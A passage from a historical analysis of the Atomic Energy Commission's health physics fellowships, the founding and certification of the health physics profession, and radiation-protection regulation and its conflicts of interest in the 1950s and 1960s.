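| Industry | 150 | 116 | 77% |
| Military | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Other employers | 53 | 17 | 32% |
| All employed | 661 | 541 | 82% |
| Further study | 162 | 136 | 84% |
| Total | 823 | 677 | 82% |

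The 59 people who did not reply make little difference to the retention rate. If they had all left the field, retention would have been 677 out of 882, or about 77%. If they had all stayed, it would have been 83%. The 93% response rate was very high for this kind of survey. When ORAU later surveyed graduate students who had done thesis research at government laboratories, 57 to 68% of them replied, according to ORAU's (2006) review of its own follow-up studies.

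How students are counted matters more. One respondent in five was still studying, and so was not yet a working health physicist. If we count only people with jobs in the field, and again assume that every non-respondent had left, the share is 541 out of 882, or 61%. This is a minimum, since many of the students presumably took health physics jobs later.

The survey covered all but 28 of the programme's 910 fellows. Some of the 28 may have died or left no address. The rest must have joined too late to be former fellows in 1971, and they are too few to make up more than one small class. Recruitment was probably shrinking before the programme ended.

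Nearly all the fellows who went into government or teaching stayed in health physics, while almost a quarter of those in industry had left it. A company can move a good physicist to another department, and has less reason than a university to keep people in the subject they trained in. The military figure is low, but it covers only 30 people, and with the draft in force some of them may not have chosen their work.

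Only six respondents worked for the commission itself, even though it paid for the programme, because most health physicists at atomic sites worked for contractors. The survey had no separate category for contractors' employees, so someone at the Oak Ridge laboratory could reasonably have come under either industry or government.

The second is more likely, judging by the people who applied for professional certification in the same period. Moeller (1972), in *History of the American Board of Health Physics*, gives their employers:

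- 28% worked at the commission's main production and test sites or its national laboratories
- 22% worked for the federal government
- 19% worked in industry
- 14% worked at universities
- 8% worked for state or local government

If former fellows had roughly the same mix of employers, and the survey had counted site and laboratory staff as industry, about 47% of the employed fellows would have been in industry. The survey found 23%. It found 39% in government, more than the 30% that federal, state and local agencies would account for by themselves. So most laboratory staff were probably counted as government, though some at university-run laboratories, such as Berkeley, may have been counted as teaching.

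The Institute's categories had also changed. In its 1953 follow-up of the general fellows, it listed 84 as working for the commission. Most of the 84 were physical scientists, who would have been more useful in a laboratory than in a government office, so the Institute was probably counting laboratory staff as commission employees then.

### The certification examination

From 1960, health physicists could take an examination set by the American Board of Health Physics, which their professional society had established to certify practitioners. The exam provides a measure of the fellows' competence that does not rely on self-reports.

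In its October 1969 letter to members, the American Board of Health Physics (1969) announced a statistical study of the roughly 400 people who had taken the written examination. Dade Moeller, a Harvard health physicist who then chaired the board, published the results as *Analysis of the Records of American Board of Health Physics Applicants*. The commission's education division paid for part of the study.

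As ORAU quotes him, Moeller found that the commission had supported the graduate training of 134 candidates. The board had reached a decision on 132 of them and certified 112, or 84.9%, compared with 63.7% of all 433 candidates whose cases it had decided. Another 149 candidates had spent at least a year in graduate school with other funding, and the board had certified 78 of them.

Moeller gives 51.7% for this last group, but 78 out of 149 is 52.3%. Either 77 successes or 151 candidates would produce his figure, and neither correction would affect the argument.

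The 63.7% figure includes the fellows, so it is a poor baseline for them. About 164 of the 301 other candidates succeeded, or 54%. The fellows' rate was 30 percentage points higher, a gap of about seven standard errors, which is too large to be explained by small numbers.

It is also possible to work out how candidates without a year of graduate school did, by subtracting the two graduate groups from the total:

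| Candidates | Number | Certified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission paid for graduate training | 132 | 112 | 85% |
| Graduate training paid for in other ways | 149 | 78 | 52% |
| Less than a year of graduate school | 152 to 168 | about 86 | 51 to 57% |

The last row gives a range because 16 candidates from outside the commission's programmes were awaiting decisions and could have belonged to either group. Borderline cases could take a long time. The American Board of Health Physics recorded in its annual report for 1968–69 that 13 of the 65 people who sat the written paper in June 1967 had an oral examination a year later, and six of them passed.

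Graduate school seems to have given no advantage to candidates who paid for it without a commission fellowship. If general academic ability were enough to pass, these candidates should have done better than those with less schooling. This makes it less convincing that the fellows succeeded simply because they were clever graduates, and suggests that something specific to the commission's programme mattered.

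The coursework seems the most likely explanation. The other graduates may not have studied radiation, and a year of organic chemistry would have helped little with questions on shielding or air sampling.

Candidates needed six years of responsible work in health physics, but could substitute graduate study for up to two of them. Candidates with less schooling may therefore have had more work experience, which could have hidden a benefit of graduate school.

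The level of the fellows' degrees does not explain their results either. Moeller's article gives certification rates of 52% for candidates with a bachelor's degree, 62% for those with one graduate year, 76% for those with a master's and 80% for those with a doctorate. Commission-supported candidates were certified at a higher rate than doctorate holders, though many had not gone beyond a master's.

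Some of the 134 may have held the advanced fellowships, which went to people who already had experience. Even if all 30 advanced fellows took the examination and passed, about 80% of the remaining candidates would have passed too.

There are two better reasons to discount the gap. Only about 15% of former fellows had taken the examination. Many of the others were too young or inexperienced to take it, but certification was voluntary, and the fellows who sought it were probably among the more committed. That applies to the other candidates too, but not necessarily to the same degree.

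The examination was not an independent test of the fellows' training. Nine of the 36 members of the fellowship board, among them Morgan, Anderson and Patterson, also served at some point on the certifying board or its panel of examiners. The examination covered counting statistics, dosimetry, radiation biology and shielding, much as the fellows' courses did, and until 1968 it consisted entirely of essay questions. A candidate who had learned the subject from these board members, or from a syllabus they had approved, would have had a good idea of what they wanted. This does not necessarily make the results misleading, since the examiners were some of the most experienced health physicists in the country.

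Certification is also weak evidence that people stayed in the field. Around 1973, the American Board of Health Physics noted that it had certified 600 people and that an "unknown number" of them were now in other fields.

### Would they have done it anyway?

In 1972, after the commission had decided to end its special fellowships, ORAU wrote to former fellows to ask what the programme had done for them. Most of those who replied said they could not have pursued a graduate degree without the fellowship. Several said they had not known what health physics was and would never have made a career of it otherwise.

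These replies are some evidence, but fewer than 30% of the roughly 2,400 special fellows sent one. The respondents were writing to the organisation that had paid them, about a programme that was closing. Most of the special fellows had studied nuclear engineering. ORAU's summary of their careers reports that 504 of the 683 respondents, "or 85 percent", were still in the field they had trained for, but the correct figure is 74%. ORAU's 2006 review repeats the mistake.

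The 1971 survey also relied on former fellows to report whether their work was health physics. Someone designing reactor shields could honestly have answered yes or no. A hospital physicist might also have been unsure, although the fellowships' official name covered hospital work.

Selection is a bigger problem, because in 1950 the committee chose about one applicant in five, and everyone who applied had already shown an interest in a narrow, little-known subject. ORAU's 2006 review similarly notes that participants in its research programmes often go on to research careers, but that many had applied because they already wanted to do research.

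The job market also helped. The Health Physics Society grew from 628 members in 1956 to nearly 3,000 in 1966, according to Kathren and Tarr. Some members lived overseas, but the growth is still far too large to be explained by the 40 or so fellows who joined the field each year, so employers must also have been hiring people from elsewhere. Several former fellows who had left their specialty told ORAU they would probably have stayed if they had received an attractive offer at graduation. ORAU concluded that a fellow's first job seemed to determine the rest of their career. If so, retention would have been lower in a worse job market, even with the same training.

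A rejected applicant could also have become a health physicist by taking a job at an atomic site. More than a third of the candidates for certification had spent less than a year in graduate school. For fellows who would otherwise have taken this route, the fellowship changed how well they were trained and perhaps how quickly they were promoted, but it did not add anyone to the profession.

The cost of each additional health physicist depends heavily on how many such people there were. Suppose that the survey's 82% holds for all 910 fellows:

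| Share who would have entered the field anyway | Additional health physicists | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 655 | $9,300 |
| 30% | 473 | $12,800 |
| 50% | 291 | $20,900 |
| 70% | 109 | $55,700 |

It seems most likely that between 30 and 60% of the fellows became working health physicists, but this is a guess, and the true figure could easily be outside that range. Fellows had chosen the subject and could have entered it without a graduate degree. However, physicists and chemists had plenty of other job offers in the 1950s, and some fellows had barely heard of health physics before they saw the advertisement.

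The Institute could have estimated the fellowship's effect, not just guessed at it, by comparing the last few people the selection committee chose with the first few on its list of alternates. The two groups must have been about equally able and interested. If 80% of those fellows and 60% of those alternates had become health physicists, the fellowship would have raised the share by roughly 20 percentage points. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes about 80 people in each group, so the Institute would have needed to follow eight fellows and eight alternates from each of ten classes.

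The Institute had the staff to do this. In 1961 it compared the graduate school performance of its nuclear engineering fellows with the ratings they had received as applicants, to help the board choose applicants who would do well. The study covered only fellows, and the Institute had less reason to ask whether the fellowships were necessary.

### Two programmes with the same sponsor

The nuclear science and engineering fellowships are the closest thing to a comparison group. The commission asked the Institute to set them up in 1956, because it needed people to develop nuclear power and the National Science Foundation's general fellowships were not producing enough. The first fellows started in 1957. Fellows could renew for a second and third year, as health physics fellows could. In all, forty-three universities took part.

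In 1971 the Institute surveyed 1,330 of these fellows. Of the 1,272 who replied, 1,053 (83%) were working or studying in the nuclear field, almost exactly the same share as in health physics. ORAU wrote that few educational programmes had retention as high as the health physics fellowships, but its own larger programme had retained about the same share.

The two figures measure slightly different things. An engineer who moved from reactor design to fuel processing, or even to radiation protection, was still in the nuclear field, whereas a health physicist who moved to reactor design had left health physics. Keeping 82% of people in the narrower occupation was therefore harder. Still, the similarity between the figures suggests that much of the retention came from what the programmes shared, including careful selection, a year or more of paid study and an industry that was hiring.

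The industrial hygiene fellowships had the same sponsor and, after the first year, the same administrator, but they never grew. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission reported that several of its installations needed more hygienists and that its expansion would increase the need. ORAU adds that reactors would require unusual materials such as beryllium, whose dust can cause a serious lung disease. The commission planned for eight fellows a year, first at Harvard and Pittsburgh and later also at Michigan and Cincinnati.

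Eighty people held the fellowships over about 11 years, so the Institute filled roughly nine places in ten despite its shortage of qualified applicants. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since each fellowship year cost more than in health physics. ORAU gives several other reasons:

- The commission needed few hygienists, so it could not justify a large recruiting effort.
- Only a few universities taught the subject, and they taught it as a specialty within their schools of public health. The Institute found it hard to define a course that suited both the schools and the commission.
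- The U.S. Public Health Service was paying for large numbers of trainees at every school of public health, and these "tended to swamp" the commission's few fellows.

Health physics had faced none of these difficulties in 1950. The commission and its contractors were the main employers, and there were no established departments whose courses the Institute had to work around. The Public Health Service later paid for radiation protection training too. Moeller's figures imply that it had supported about 50 of the certification candidates, compared with the commission's 134. By then the commission's programme was well established and had trained some of the people teaching the subject.

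Seventy-seven of the 80 industrial hygienists replied to the 1971 survey, and 68% of them worked in nuclear fields. That figure probably understates how many were still using their training. The survey correctly counted hygienists who left atomic plants to control dust in foundries as losses to the nuclear programme, but they were still working as industrial hygienists. The commission closed the fellowships in 1963.

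## How did the trainees become a recognised profession?

In 1950 health physicists had jobs and graduate courses but no association of their own, and some other scientists thought their work was semi-professional at best.

Members of an established profession, such as doctors, control four things: a body of knowledge, entry to the occupation, standards of practice, and a field of work closed to outsiders. Between 1955 and 1960, health physicists gained a good deal of control over their body of knowledge and a little over entry. They shared the setting of standards with other experts, and anyone could still do the work without joining them.

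### A branch of hygiene?

Elda Anderson probably did the most to turn the trainees into a group. She had worked as a physicist on the bomb at Los Alamos and was present at the first test explosion. According to the biographical entry *Anderson, Elda*, she left in 1947, determined to protect people from radiation, and returned to teaching in Milwaukee. In 1949 she took charge of health physics training at the Oak Ridge laboratory. Kathren and Tarr report that many of her former students remembered her wistfully asking where they would be in ten years. She wanted them to keep in touch and worried that health physicists would get lost among larger professions.

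The students who took up her idea most publicly had left the commission's laboratories, where health physicists could already attend conferences. Frank Bradley, who trained under Anderson in 1949–50 and then ran radiation safety at Ohio State University, told Walchuk that people like him worked "in relative isolation".

Another former student, Saul Harris, worked for the State of New York. In November 1952 he published a letter in the trade magazine *Nucleonics* calling for a radiation protection society. He wanted closer contact between people inside the commission's programme and those outside it, such as safety engineers and state officials. The editors added a note that they saw no need for a separate organisation. The executive secretary of the American Industrial Hygiene Association replied the next year that radiation protection was "simply a new emphasized phase" of occupational health.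 Some health physicists agreed, while others preferred a tie with the medical physicists.

The hygienists had a reasonable case. Health physicists sampled air for dust and tested workers' urine, as hygienists did for lead and other poisons. At the new society's first annual meeting in 1956, members heard papers on uranium dust and on uranium in urine, but also several on measuring neutrons, in which most hygienists had no training. A section within the hygiene association could have given Harris the contact he wanted, but it could not have given Anderson a profession with its own name.

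### A dinner in Columbus

Bradley wrote to Anderson in May 1954 and again in September to suggest a conference. That November Anderson asked health physicists around the country for topics and speakers, on behalf of what she called a "self-appointed committee (membership unknown)". She told them that Walter Claus, the commission biophysicist who had helped choose the 1950 fellows, also wanted a conference.

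The commission cooperated, and one of its isotope officials joined the programme committee. Anderson supplied the mailing lists. The meeting took place at Ohio State in Columbus on 13–15 June 1955, with sessions on measuring dose, waste disposal, air sampling and legislation. Bradley recalled that the commission was nervous about publicity for a lecture on genetics, so the speaker gave it in a crowded faculty dining room.

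People arriving on the first day of the conference received a leaflet listing ten ways health physicists might organise. They could form their own society, with or without a journal, or affiliate with one of four existing bodies, including the hygiene association and the American Nuclear Society. That evening the commission's former fellows met for dinner. Karl Morgan spoke in favour of organising, and Lauriston Taylor, a physicist at the National Bureau of Standards, asked who counted as a "qualified expert". The group then voted 180 to 15 to form a society, with no journal, no paid officers and dues of $2 a year.

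The vote was less casual than Kathren and Tarr suggest when they write that the group "drifted" there. Bradley remembered that Morgan, Anderson and the committee met in his office just before the conference and decided to find out whether enough people wanted a society. He then booked a lecture hall for the purpose. A safety director influential in the hygiene association joked that they would railroad the society through.

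Former fellows may well have been the largest group in the room, and they had just heard Morgan's speech, but they cannot have been all 195 voters. If the early classes were near the programme's average size, only about 250 to 300 people had held fellowships by then, and two-thirds of them would not have come to one dinner.

After the vote, members still disagreed about whether the society should stay separate. The chairman of a committee on affiliation told Morgan that this was the most controversial issue the society faced. Some members thought a new society unnecessary, while others were still bitter about the founding of a research society a few years earlier. Most of the organisations the committee approached responded favourably, but in June 1957 the committee recommended that the society stay separate.

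Members also argued about the name. People from Oak Ridge liked "health physics", while Bradley said people from the University of Chicago preferred "radiological physics", the term in the fellowships' official title. A committee considered 11 names and put two to the 1956 meeting: Health Physics Society and Society for Radiation Protection. Someone then proposed a third from the floor. Bradley thought this split the opposition and let "Health Physics Society" win. But he, like Kathren and Tarr, also says the name won a majority. If so, a split among its opponents could not have changed the result.

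### Members and a journal

The society asked new members for two sponsors and either a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience in health physics. Morgan's foreword to the proceedings of the first annual meeting, held in June 1956, puts the number of charter members at 748. Kathren and Tarr give a lower figure of 628, probably because more people had joined by the time Morgan wrote the foreword.

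These rules gave the society some control over who could join it, but nobody who lost their membership had to stop working as a health physicist. By Kathren's account, officials later applied the rules so rigidly that they refused full membership to a certified health physicist in 1970. Membership fell from about 3,100 in 1966 to about 2,500 before recovering, though partly because overseas members left to join new societies in their own countries.

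Health physicists gained control over knowledge mostly through their journal, where their own editors and reviewers could decide which methods deserved publication. In 1955 members had voted against having a journal, but two years later 89% supported it. The directors turned down an offer from Britain's hospital physicists to publish one jointly, and the first issue of *Health Physics* appeared in June 1958. The journal received 75 manuscripts in its first year and about twice as many five years later.

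A small circle of people made these decisions. Morgan edited the journal, and both of his associate editors also worked at Oak Ridge. The directors worried about publishing too many papers from a single laboratory, so they appointed 50 advisers from 17 countries. Members in the western states complained that Oak Ridge people ran the society's committees too. The society began to recognise regional chapters in 1959, partly in answer to this complaint.

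### One hundred guinea pigs

The society's certifying board was its most ambitious attempt to control entry to the profession. In December 1955, a membership committee first proposed certifying people as radiation safety officers. Anderson chaired the committee that worked out a plan. Members became keener on the plan after the federal civil service classed health physicists as specialised industrial hygienists, which was roughly how the hygiene association had described them in 1953.

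Many members objected to the plan, its methods or its pace, and some wrote strong letters to Anderson. *From the ABHP Attic* (Bronson, 1998) prints a letter in which John Healy, one of Du Pont's wartime trainees, recalls that he too asked how anyone could certify people in a field as broad as health physics. An expert on reactor shielding might know little about plutonium in the lungs.

Anderson answered that the board would test the basics that every specialty needed, rather than certify knowledge of any one specialty. Beyond that, it would consider whether a person would turn down a job they could not handle, could learn new things, and had good judgement. This was a sensible answer, but a written examination cannot show whether someone who can calculate a dose would also refuse work beyond their competence. The board therefore also contacted each applicant's supervisor and references.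 Certified health physicists also had to sign a code of ethics, which Healy developed, according to the American Academy of Health Physics' *McAdams Award Honorees*.

The American Board of Health Physics needed a minimum standard, so it reviewed the careers of 100 people it believed were representative of competent health physicists. It set the standard from their records and then agreed to certify all 100 without an examination. In its first annual report, the board called them its "guinea pigs". The method was circular, since people whose records define a standard are likely to meet it, but there were no certified health physicists yet to examine them.

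During 1960 other well-qualified people could gain certification without an examination if the board agreed unanimously. The board used a points system for education and experience to help it decide. It also certified six senior figures without fees or investigation, including Morgan, Parker and the board's own vice president, Taylor.

Fifteen candidates sat the first examination, a four-hour written paper, at the society's Boston meeting on 28 June 1960. Their average score was 58.7%. The annual report records that 11 passed, while Kathren and Tarr write that the board certified 13. Both figures may be right, since the board had concluded that oral examinations were needed to supplement written papers, and two more candidates may have been certified later.

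The board certified 196 people in 1960. At most 13 of them had taken the June examination, so at least 183, or 93%, were certified without one. Certification therefore mainly recognised people who already had good reputations at first. It began to test newcomers only as the examination became the normal route, and Moeller's pass rates come from that later period.

Healy had also wanted the board to make its own decisions without the society dominating it. The board became a separate corporation in December 1960, after New York's education department, which handled professional licensing there, investigated it and gave permission. The board heard unofficially that the department had never before let a private group certify professionals. The permission was a form of state recognition, but it did not give certified health physicists any exclusive right to practise.

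### Licences and dose records

Before 1954 the government had a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build reactors under licence and made the commission responsible for regulating them. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the commission drew up its radiation rules. It proposed them in July 1955, the month after the Columbus vote, and they became Part 20 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 20).

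The commission took its numerical limits from the National Committee on Radiation Protection, an expert advisory body. Taylor chaired that committee and became the society's president in 1958, so health physicists influenced the standards. Geneticists also influenced them. After the National Academy of Sciences warned in 1956 about inherited damage, the committee cut its recommended limit for workers from 15 rem a year to an average of 5. Many commenters called the lower limit unnecessary, but the commission adopted it, effective January 1961.

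The lower limit gave health physicists more work. The technician repairing the pump two metres from the cobalt source could now spend an average of about 18 minutes a week there, down from 55. To get the same work done, an employer had to add shielding, find a faster method or share the job among three people.

The new limit also made records valuable. Over a working life, a person could receive a total of:

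5 rem × (age − 18)

A worker who stayed under that total could take as much as 12 rem in one year, but only if the employer had adequate records of earlier exposure. For example, a 30-year-old worker who has received 50 rem so far has a lifetime limit of 5 × 12, or 60 rem, and can take another 10 this year. Without the records, the employer has to assume the worst and keep the worker to 5. Good dose records could therefore let a company use this worker for up to twice as much work near radiation, which is a reason to pay someone to keep the records.

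The rules applied only to some employers. The Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Issues Effective Regulation on Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (1957) announced that they would take effect on 28 February 1957 and cover activities licensed by the commission. The preamble to the commission's *Standards for Protection Against Radiation* describes these activities as the possession or use of nuclear materials under licence. The rules did not cover X-ray machines or unlicensed work that contractors did for the commission. The commission had applied the National Committee's limits at its own sites since 1947, and needed health physicists there whether or not it regulated anyone else.

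People had needed permission to use radioactive isotopes for years before 10 CFR 20. A commission form valid until July 1954, filed with a letter from Bizzell, an official in the commission's radiological safety branch, already refers to isotope users "holding authorizations". Applicants for a licence had to show that they had the training and experience to use the material safely, but they did not have to employ a health physicist. A doctor giving patients small amounts of radioactive iodine could presumably qualify without one.

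By September 1958 the commission had roughly 4,000 licensees, while the society had just over 1,000 members, many of whom worked at the commission's laboratories. Most licensees must therefore have managed without a member. Universities and companies that used isotopes in many departments had more reason to hire one. Bradley at Ohio State and Artie Emmons at Michigan, both trained at Oak Ridge, held such posts before the commission issued 10 CFR 20.

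### What G. William Morgan did

The Health Physics Society calls G. William Morgan (not Karl Morgan) "instrumental" in developing the first regulations that became part of 10 CFR 20, and says he also helped to establish the fellowship programme. If so, the same official worked on both the regulations that added to the demand for health physicists and the fellowships that added to the supply.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *G. William Morgan* makes the same claims in similar words and refers readers to the society's lecture series, so it is probably not independent evidence. The society also had reason to be generous to Morgan, since he left it the money for those lectures.

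Some evidence supports Morgan's role in writing the rules. At Columbus in June 1955, he spoke about the commission's radiological safety programme and isotope distribution, and co-wrote a talk on waste disposal at laboratories outside the commission. He was therefore working on the safety of outside users just before the commission published its proposal. But he did not write the rules alone. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Draft of Health and Safety Regulations for AEC Licenses* (1955) is a memo from the chairman of a committee that had just finished the first reasonably complete version, and Morgan may have sat on that committee or advised it.

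His part in the fellowships is harder to confirm. He was not one of the six people who chose the 1950 fellows. He could have helped set up the programme two years earlier, but the only evidence for this seems to be the society's statement. Even if he worked on both the fellowships and the rules, this would not show that the commission planned the rules to create jobs for its fellows. In early 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that unnecessary regulation would kill the atomic industry before it got started.

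### Money, rules or organising?

One sign that government money mattered is that most of the society's early leaders worked for the commission or its contractors. Seven of the 13 people on the interim board worked at the commission's laboratories, and another worked for the commission itself. Most of the interim board had trained at Oak Ridge. On the first permanent board, all but two of the 13 members came from the commission or its contractors. The commission also helped with the founding conference, and the society's directors approved the journal at a meeting in the commission's New York offices.

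However, this money did more by creating jobs than by paying for fellowships. Even if four in five of the early fellows had joined the society, they would have made up no more than about two-fifths of its members in 1956. Many of the others must have learned the work on the commission's payroll. Money also does not explain why health physicists wanted a separate profession, since the commission also paid to train industrial hygienists, who joined an existing one.

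Government rules came too late to explain the founding. Health physicists voted for a society a month before the commission proposed 10 CFR 20, and 20 months before it took effect. The rules could still explain why the society grew so much afterwards, but the membership figures show no sudden change:

| Period | Growth in members | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| June 1956 to early 1958 | 628 to 1,000 | about 220 |
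| Early 1958 to late 1962 | 1,000 to 2,000 | just over 200 |
| Late 1962 to 1966 | 2,000 to nearly 3,000 | about 280 |

This is a weak test because the dates are approximate, the totals include overseas members, and some employers may have hired people as soon as they saw the 1955 proposal. The rules probably mattered most in industry and universities, where about a third of Moeller's applicants for certification worked. But isotope permits had already created some of those jobs, and companies building reactors would have wanted some health physicists even without a regulator.

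The practitioners repeatedly chose to remain separate, which is the best evidence that they organised themselves. They could have joined the hygiene association in 1955, affiliated with another society in 1957 or shared the British journal. Meanwhile, the federal civil service classed them as hygienists, so the government that paid for their training had not recognised them as a distinct profession. Anderson and her former students pressed for that recognition themselves. But they did much of this while working for the commission's contractors, and it is hard to imagine a society of this size in 1955 without the commission's laboratories.

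Government money probably explains why there were enough health physicists to form a profession. The profession was not a branch of industrial hygiene because health physicists organised themselves. If the Columbus vote had gone the other way, most of them would have kept the same jobs and used the same instruments. They might still have had an examination and a journal, but hygienists would have had a lot of influence over both.

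## Could people trained with the commission's money judge the commission's work?

Health physicists trained with the commission's money could usually decide how long a worker stayed beside a radioactive source, but they had much less say when their findings threatened weapons tests or the uranium supply.

The commission's main duties under federal law were to develop and test nuclear weapons, encourage private companies to use atomic energy, and regulate those companies. It also paid for the fellowships, approved what universities taught the fellows, and funded the laboratories where many of them later worked. A health physicist who thought the permissible dose was too high would often have been disagreeing with the agency that enforced the limit, had paid for their degree, and now paid their salary.

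Only two of the 13 members of the Health Physics Society's first permanent board came from outside the commission's circle, and even they were not complete outsiders. Kathren and Tarr identify them as G. W. C. Tait of Chalk River, Canada's atomic laboratory, and R. G. Gallaghar of the insurance company Liberty Mutual. Liberty Mutual, which sold more workers' compensation insurance than any other American company, had reason to want safe workplaces but also had to pay the claims. According to Mazuzan and Walker, two of its spokesmen told Congress in 1959 that there was no emergency that called for a federal compensation scheme for radiation workers.

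By 1974 only four of the society's 15 officers and board members came from the commission's circle, and seven worked at universities. The society had become less dependent on the commission, though a university researcher could still depend on a commission grant.

In March 1959 an advisory committee to the U.S. Public Health Service argued that one agency should not both promote and regulate atomic energy, as the commission did, and proposed giving the Service final authority over radiation safety. Most of the committee's members came from public health, and the Service stood to gain a larger budget. President Eisenhower's budget office agreed that, given the charges of a conflict of interest, some change was needed to restore public confidence, but it did not want the future of radiation to depend on officials whose main mission was health. Eisenhower instead created the Federal Radiation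 Council, a group of cabinet secretaries and the commission's chairman, to advise him on exposure standards. The chairman, John McCone, told his staff that this would have "no effect on any activities" of the commission.

### What Morgan came to believe

Karl Morgan is the critics' strongest source, because he built much of what he later attacked. In the first issue of *Health Physics*, in 1958, he wrote that the future of the nuclear age "rests in large measure on the successful control of radiation exposure". His *New York Times* obituary quotes the line, and Nuclear Green's *K Z Morgan Angry Genie of ORNL* (2008) reproduces part of that obituary. On this view, protecting workers hardly conflicted with promoting atomic energy, since an industry that injured people would fail.

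After Morgan left Oak Ridge in 1972, he testified in more than 150 court cases, trying to help people who said radiation had injured them. Publishers Weekly's review of his memoir, *The Angry Genie*, describes him as an outspoken critic of the nuclear power industry. SRIC, an advocacy group, quotes him as saying that no level of exposure is "safe".

His most specific charges come from an interview with federal officials, the Department of Energy's *Health Physicist Karl Z. Morgan, Ph.D*:

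- He faced constant pressure at Oak Ridge to shred records, especially film-badge readings, and fought against it.
- The Department of Justice ran courses that taught health physicists and lawyers how to defeat injury claims.
- The laboratory's chemical technologists kept trying to take research on radioactive waste away from his division, and engineers took it over after he left.
- He and his colleagues spent ten years getting raw exposure data out of the government for an independent study of cancer among atomic workers.

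The film-badge charge is the most serious, because the badges were the main evidence of how much radiation workers had received. Morgan did not say who applied the pressure or whether anyone gave in to it. The epidemiologist Alice Stewart later used badge readings from Oak Ridge, Hanford and other sites in the cancer study, so many of the records survived, though particular files could still have disappeared.

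The courses are harder to judge. Morgan had not attended one, although he named a lecturer. Any government that expects lawsuits will prepare its expert witnesses, and Morgan usually testified for the other side. Still, a health physicist who keeps a worker's dose records and then helps contest that worker's claim has an obvious conflict of interest. The dispute over waste research may have been an ordinary fight over jurisdiction.

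It would be better to have corroboration for all of this, because Morgan was approaching 90 and said he depended mostly on memory. He wrongly blamed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant partly on energy stored in irradiated material. He also claimed, without giving evidence, that four women had been killed after opposing nuclear power.

CCNR's *Karl Morgan*, a page by a Canadian campaign group, makes the stronger claim that Morgan resigned in 1972 because his superiors ordered him to suppress information about the toxicity of plutonium. The Department of Energy transcript describes him as a retiree. A quarrel could have hastened his retirement, but the page's account needs better evidence.

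Most of Morgan's public criticism came after he left the commission's contractor. He may have kept quiet earlier because of his salary, or he may have changed his mind as evidence about low doses accumulated. In his memoir he regretted how little he had known during the war, which supports the second explanation, though both could be true.

Other people criticised the limits while working at institutions that the commission supported. By 1956 Hoyt Whipple, a professor at Rochester, had argued that atomic power plants should use limits ten times lower. In 1969 John Gofman, a physician and biophysicist at the commission's Livermore laboratory, and his colleague Arthur Tamplin argued that the limit for the general public was at least ten times too high. The commission disputed their estimates of how many cancers exposure at that limit would cause. Commission funding did not stop everyone from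 criticising the limits, but nobody can count the people who had doubts and said nothing.

Even complete dose records could not have settled these arguments. Suppose that 10,000 workers each receive 10 rem over their careers. On modern estimates, each rem adds about 0.05% to a person's chance of dying from cancer, so the expected number of extra deaths is:

10,000 × 10 × 0.0005 = 50

About 2,000 of the workers would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 40. A study of this size could easily miss the 50. Honest experts could therefore look at the same records and disagree about whether the limit was safe, so it mattered more who employed them.

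### Who could stop the work?

Defenders of the profession can reply that an outsider would have seen very little. A health physicist employed on the site knew which pipes were contaminated and could take radiation readings beside the workers during a job.

An accident in Houston in March 1957 suggests what could happen when nobody at the scene did this. Two employees of M. W. Kellogg, a construction firm with a commission licence, opened a container of radioactive iridium pellets. A monitor showed more than 500 roentgens an hour, enough to deliver the weekly limit of 0.3 roentgen in about two seconds. Neither man checked himself with a meter afterwards, and both carried radioactive particles home to their families. Mazuzan and Walker report that Kellogg told the commission more than five weeks later. The delay broke no rule, because licensees did not yet have to report accidents.

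The commission made them do so from that May. By December it had heard of 28 abnormal situations among the holders of about 6,100 licences, none in the most serious category. In 1962 it told a House subcommittee that its contractors and licensees had very few cases of overexposure. These figures are encouraging, but employers took most of the measurements behind them.

Workers had few ways to check. In 1959 the commission proposed that licensees regularly tell each worker their accumulated dose. Many licensees objected, and industry spokesmen said the reports would alarm people who did not understand them. The commission gave way and required licensees to provide the information only when a worker asked for it.

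The commission was firmer about the lower limit for workers, which it adopted despite the objections. Commissioner John Floberg said safety standards should not depend on how convenient they made the work.

But the commission took four years to put into effect the lower limit that the National Committee on Radiation Protection recommended in January 1957. Harold Price, the official responsible for licensing, said his staff would have moved faster if they had foreseen how much Congress and the public would come to care about radiation. In those four years a worker at the old limit could have received 60 rem, compared with 20 at the new average, though most workers presumably received far less.

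The experts recommended raising some limits and lowering others. In 1961 the Federal Radiation Council cut the guideline for iodine-131 in water to a seventh of its earlier level but tripled those for radium-226 and strontium-90, because new research had changed the estimates. This is modest evidence that the experts were following the science, since people who only wanted to please the atomic industry would have had little reason to tighten any limits.

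Health physicists also won some arguments with production managers, most clearly when Herbert Parker campaigned for longer cooling of Hanford's fuel. But in December 1949 the plant set this precaution aside for a military experiment known as the Green Run. It deliberately dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days instead of the usual 80 or 90, which left several hundred times as much iodine-131 in the fuel. One of Morgan's interviewers explained that the military wanted to learn how to monitor the Soviet atomic programme from its fallout.

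Morgan said that people had discussed a deliberate release at Oak Ridge with him too, and that it would have happened only over his dead body. His interviewers had found documents that might describe either a release or only a proposal for one. Morgan was almost certain that the laboratory's leaders would also have refused, so even if the release never took place, it is hard to conclude that his opposition prevented it.

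### The uranium mines

The uranium mines were probably the worst failure of radiation protection in these years. They show how much independent experts could achieve without the power to enforce their advice.

Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas. Radon decays into other radioactive substances, called radon daughters, which cling to dust and can lodge in the lungs. In 1950 the Public Health Service began studying American mines at the request of Colorado and several uranium companies, and the commission provided some of the money. In 48 mines the median radon level was 31 times the limit the Service had calculated. Jesse Johnson, who was responsible for the commission's uranium supply, praised the Service's report as "sane and objective", but worried that news stories about it would reduce production.

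By late 1958 the surgeon general, LeRoy Burney, had early evidence that miners were dying of lung cancer. He suggested that the commission require mines to meet state health standards, since it was the only buyer of their ore. The commission's general counsel replied that its authority over private mines was "very doubtful".

The commission did have authority over 17 mines on government land, which it leased to private companies. After inspections in 1959, it insisted that the companies install better ventilation. The table shows how average levels of radon daughters changed relative to the agreed target, known as the working level.

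| Average in the mine | 1959 | June 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the working level | 3 mines | 8 mines |
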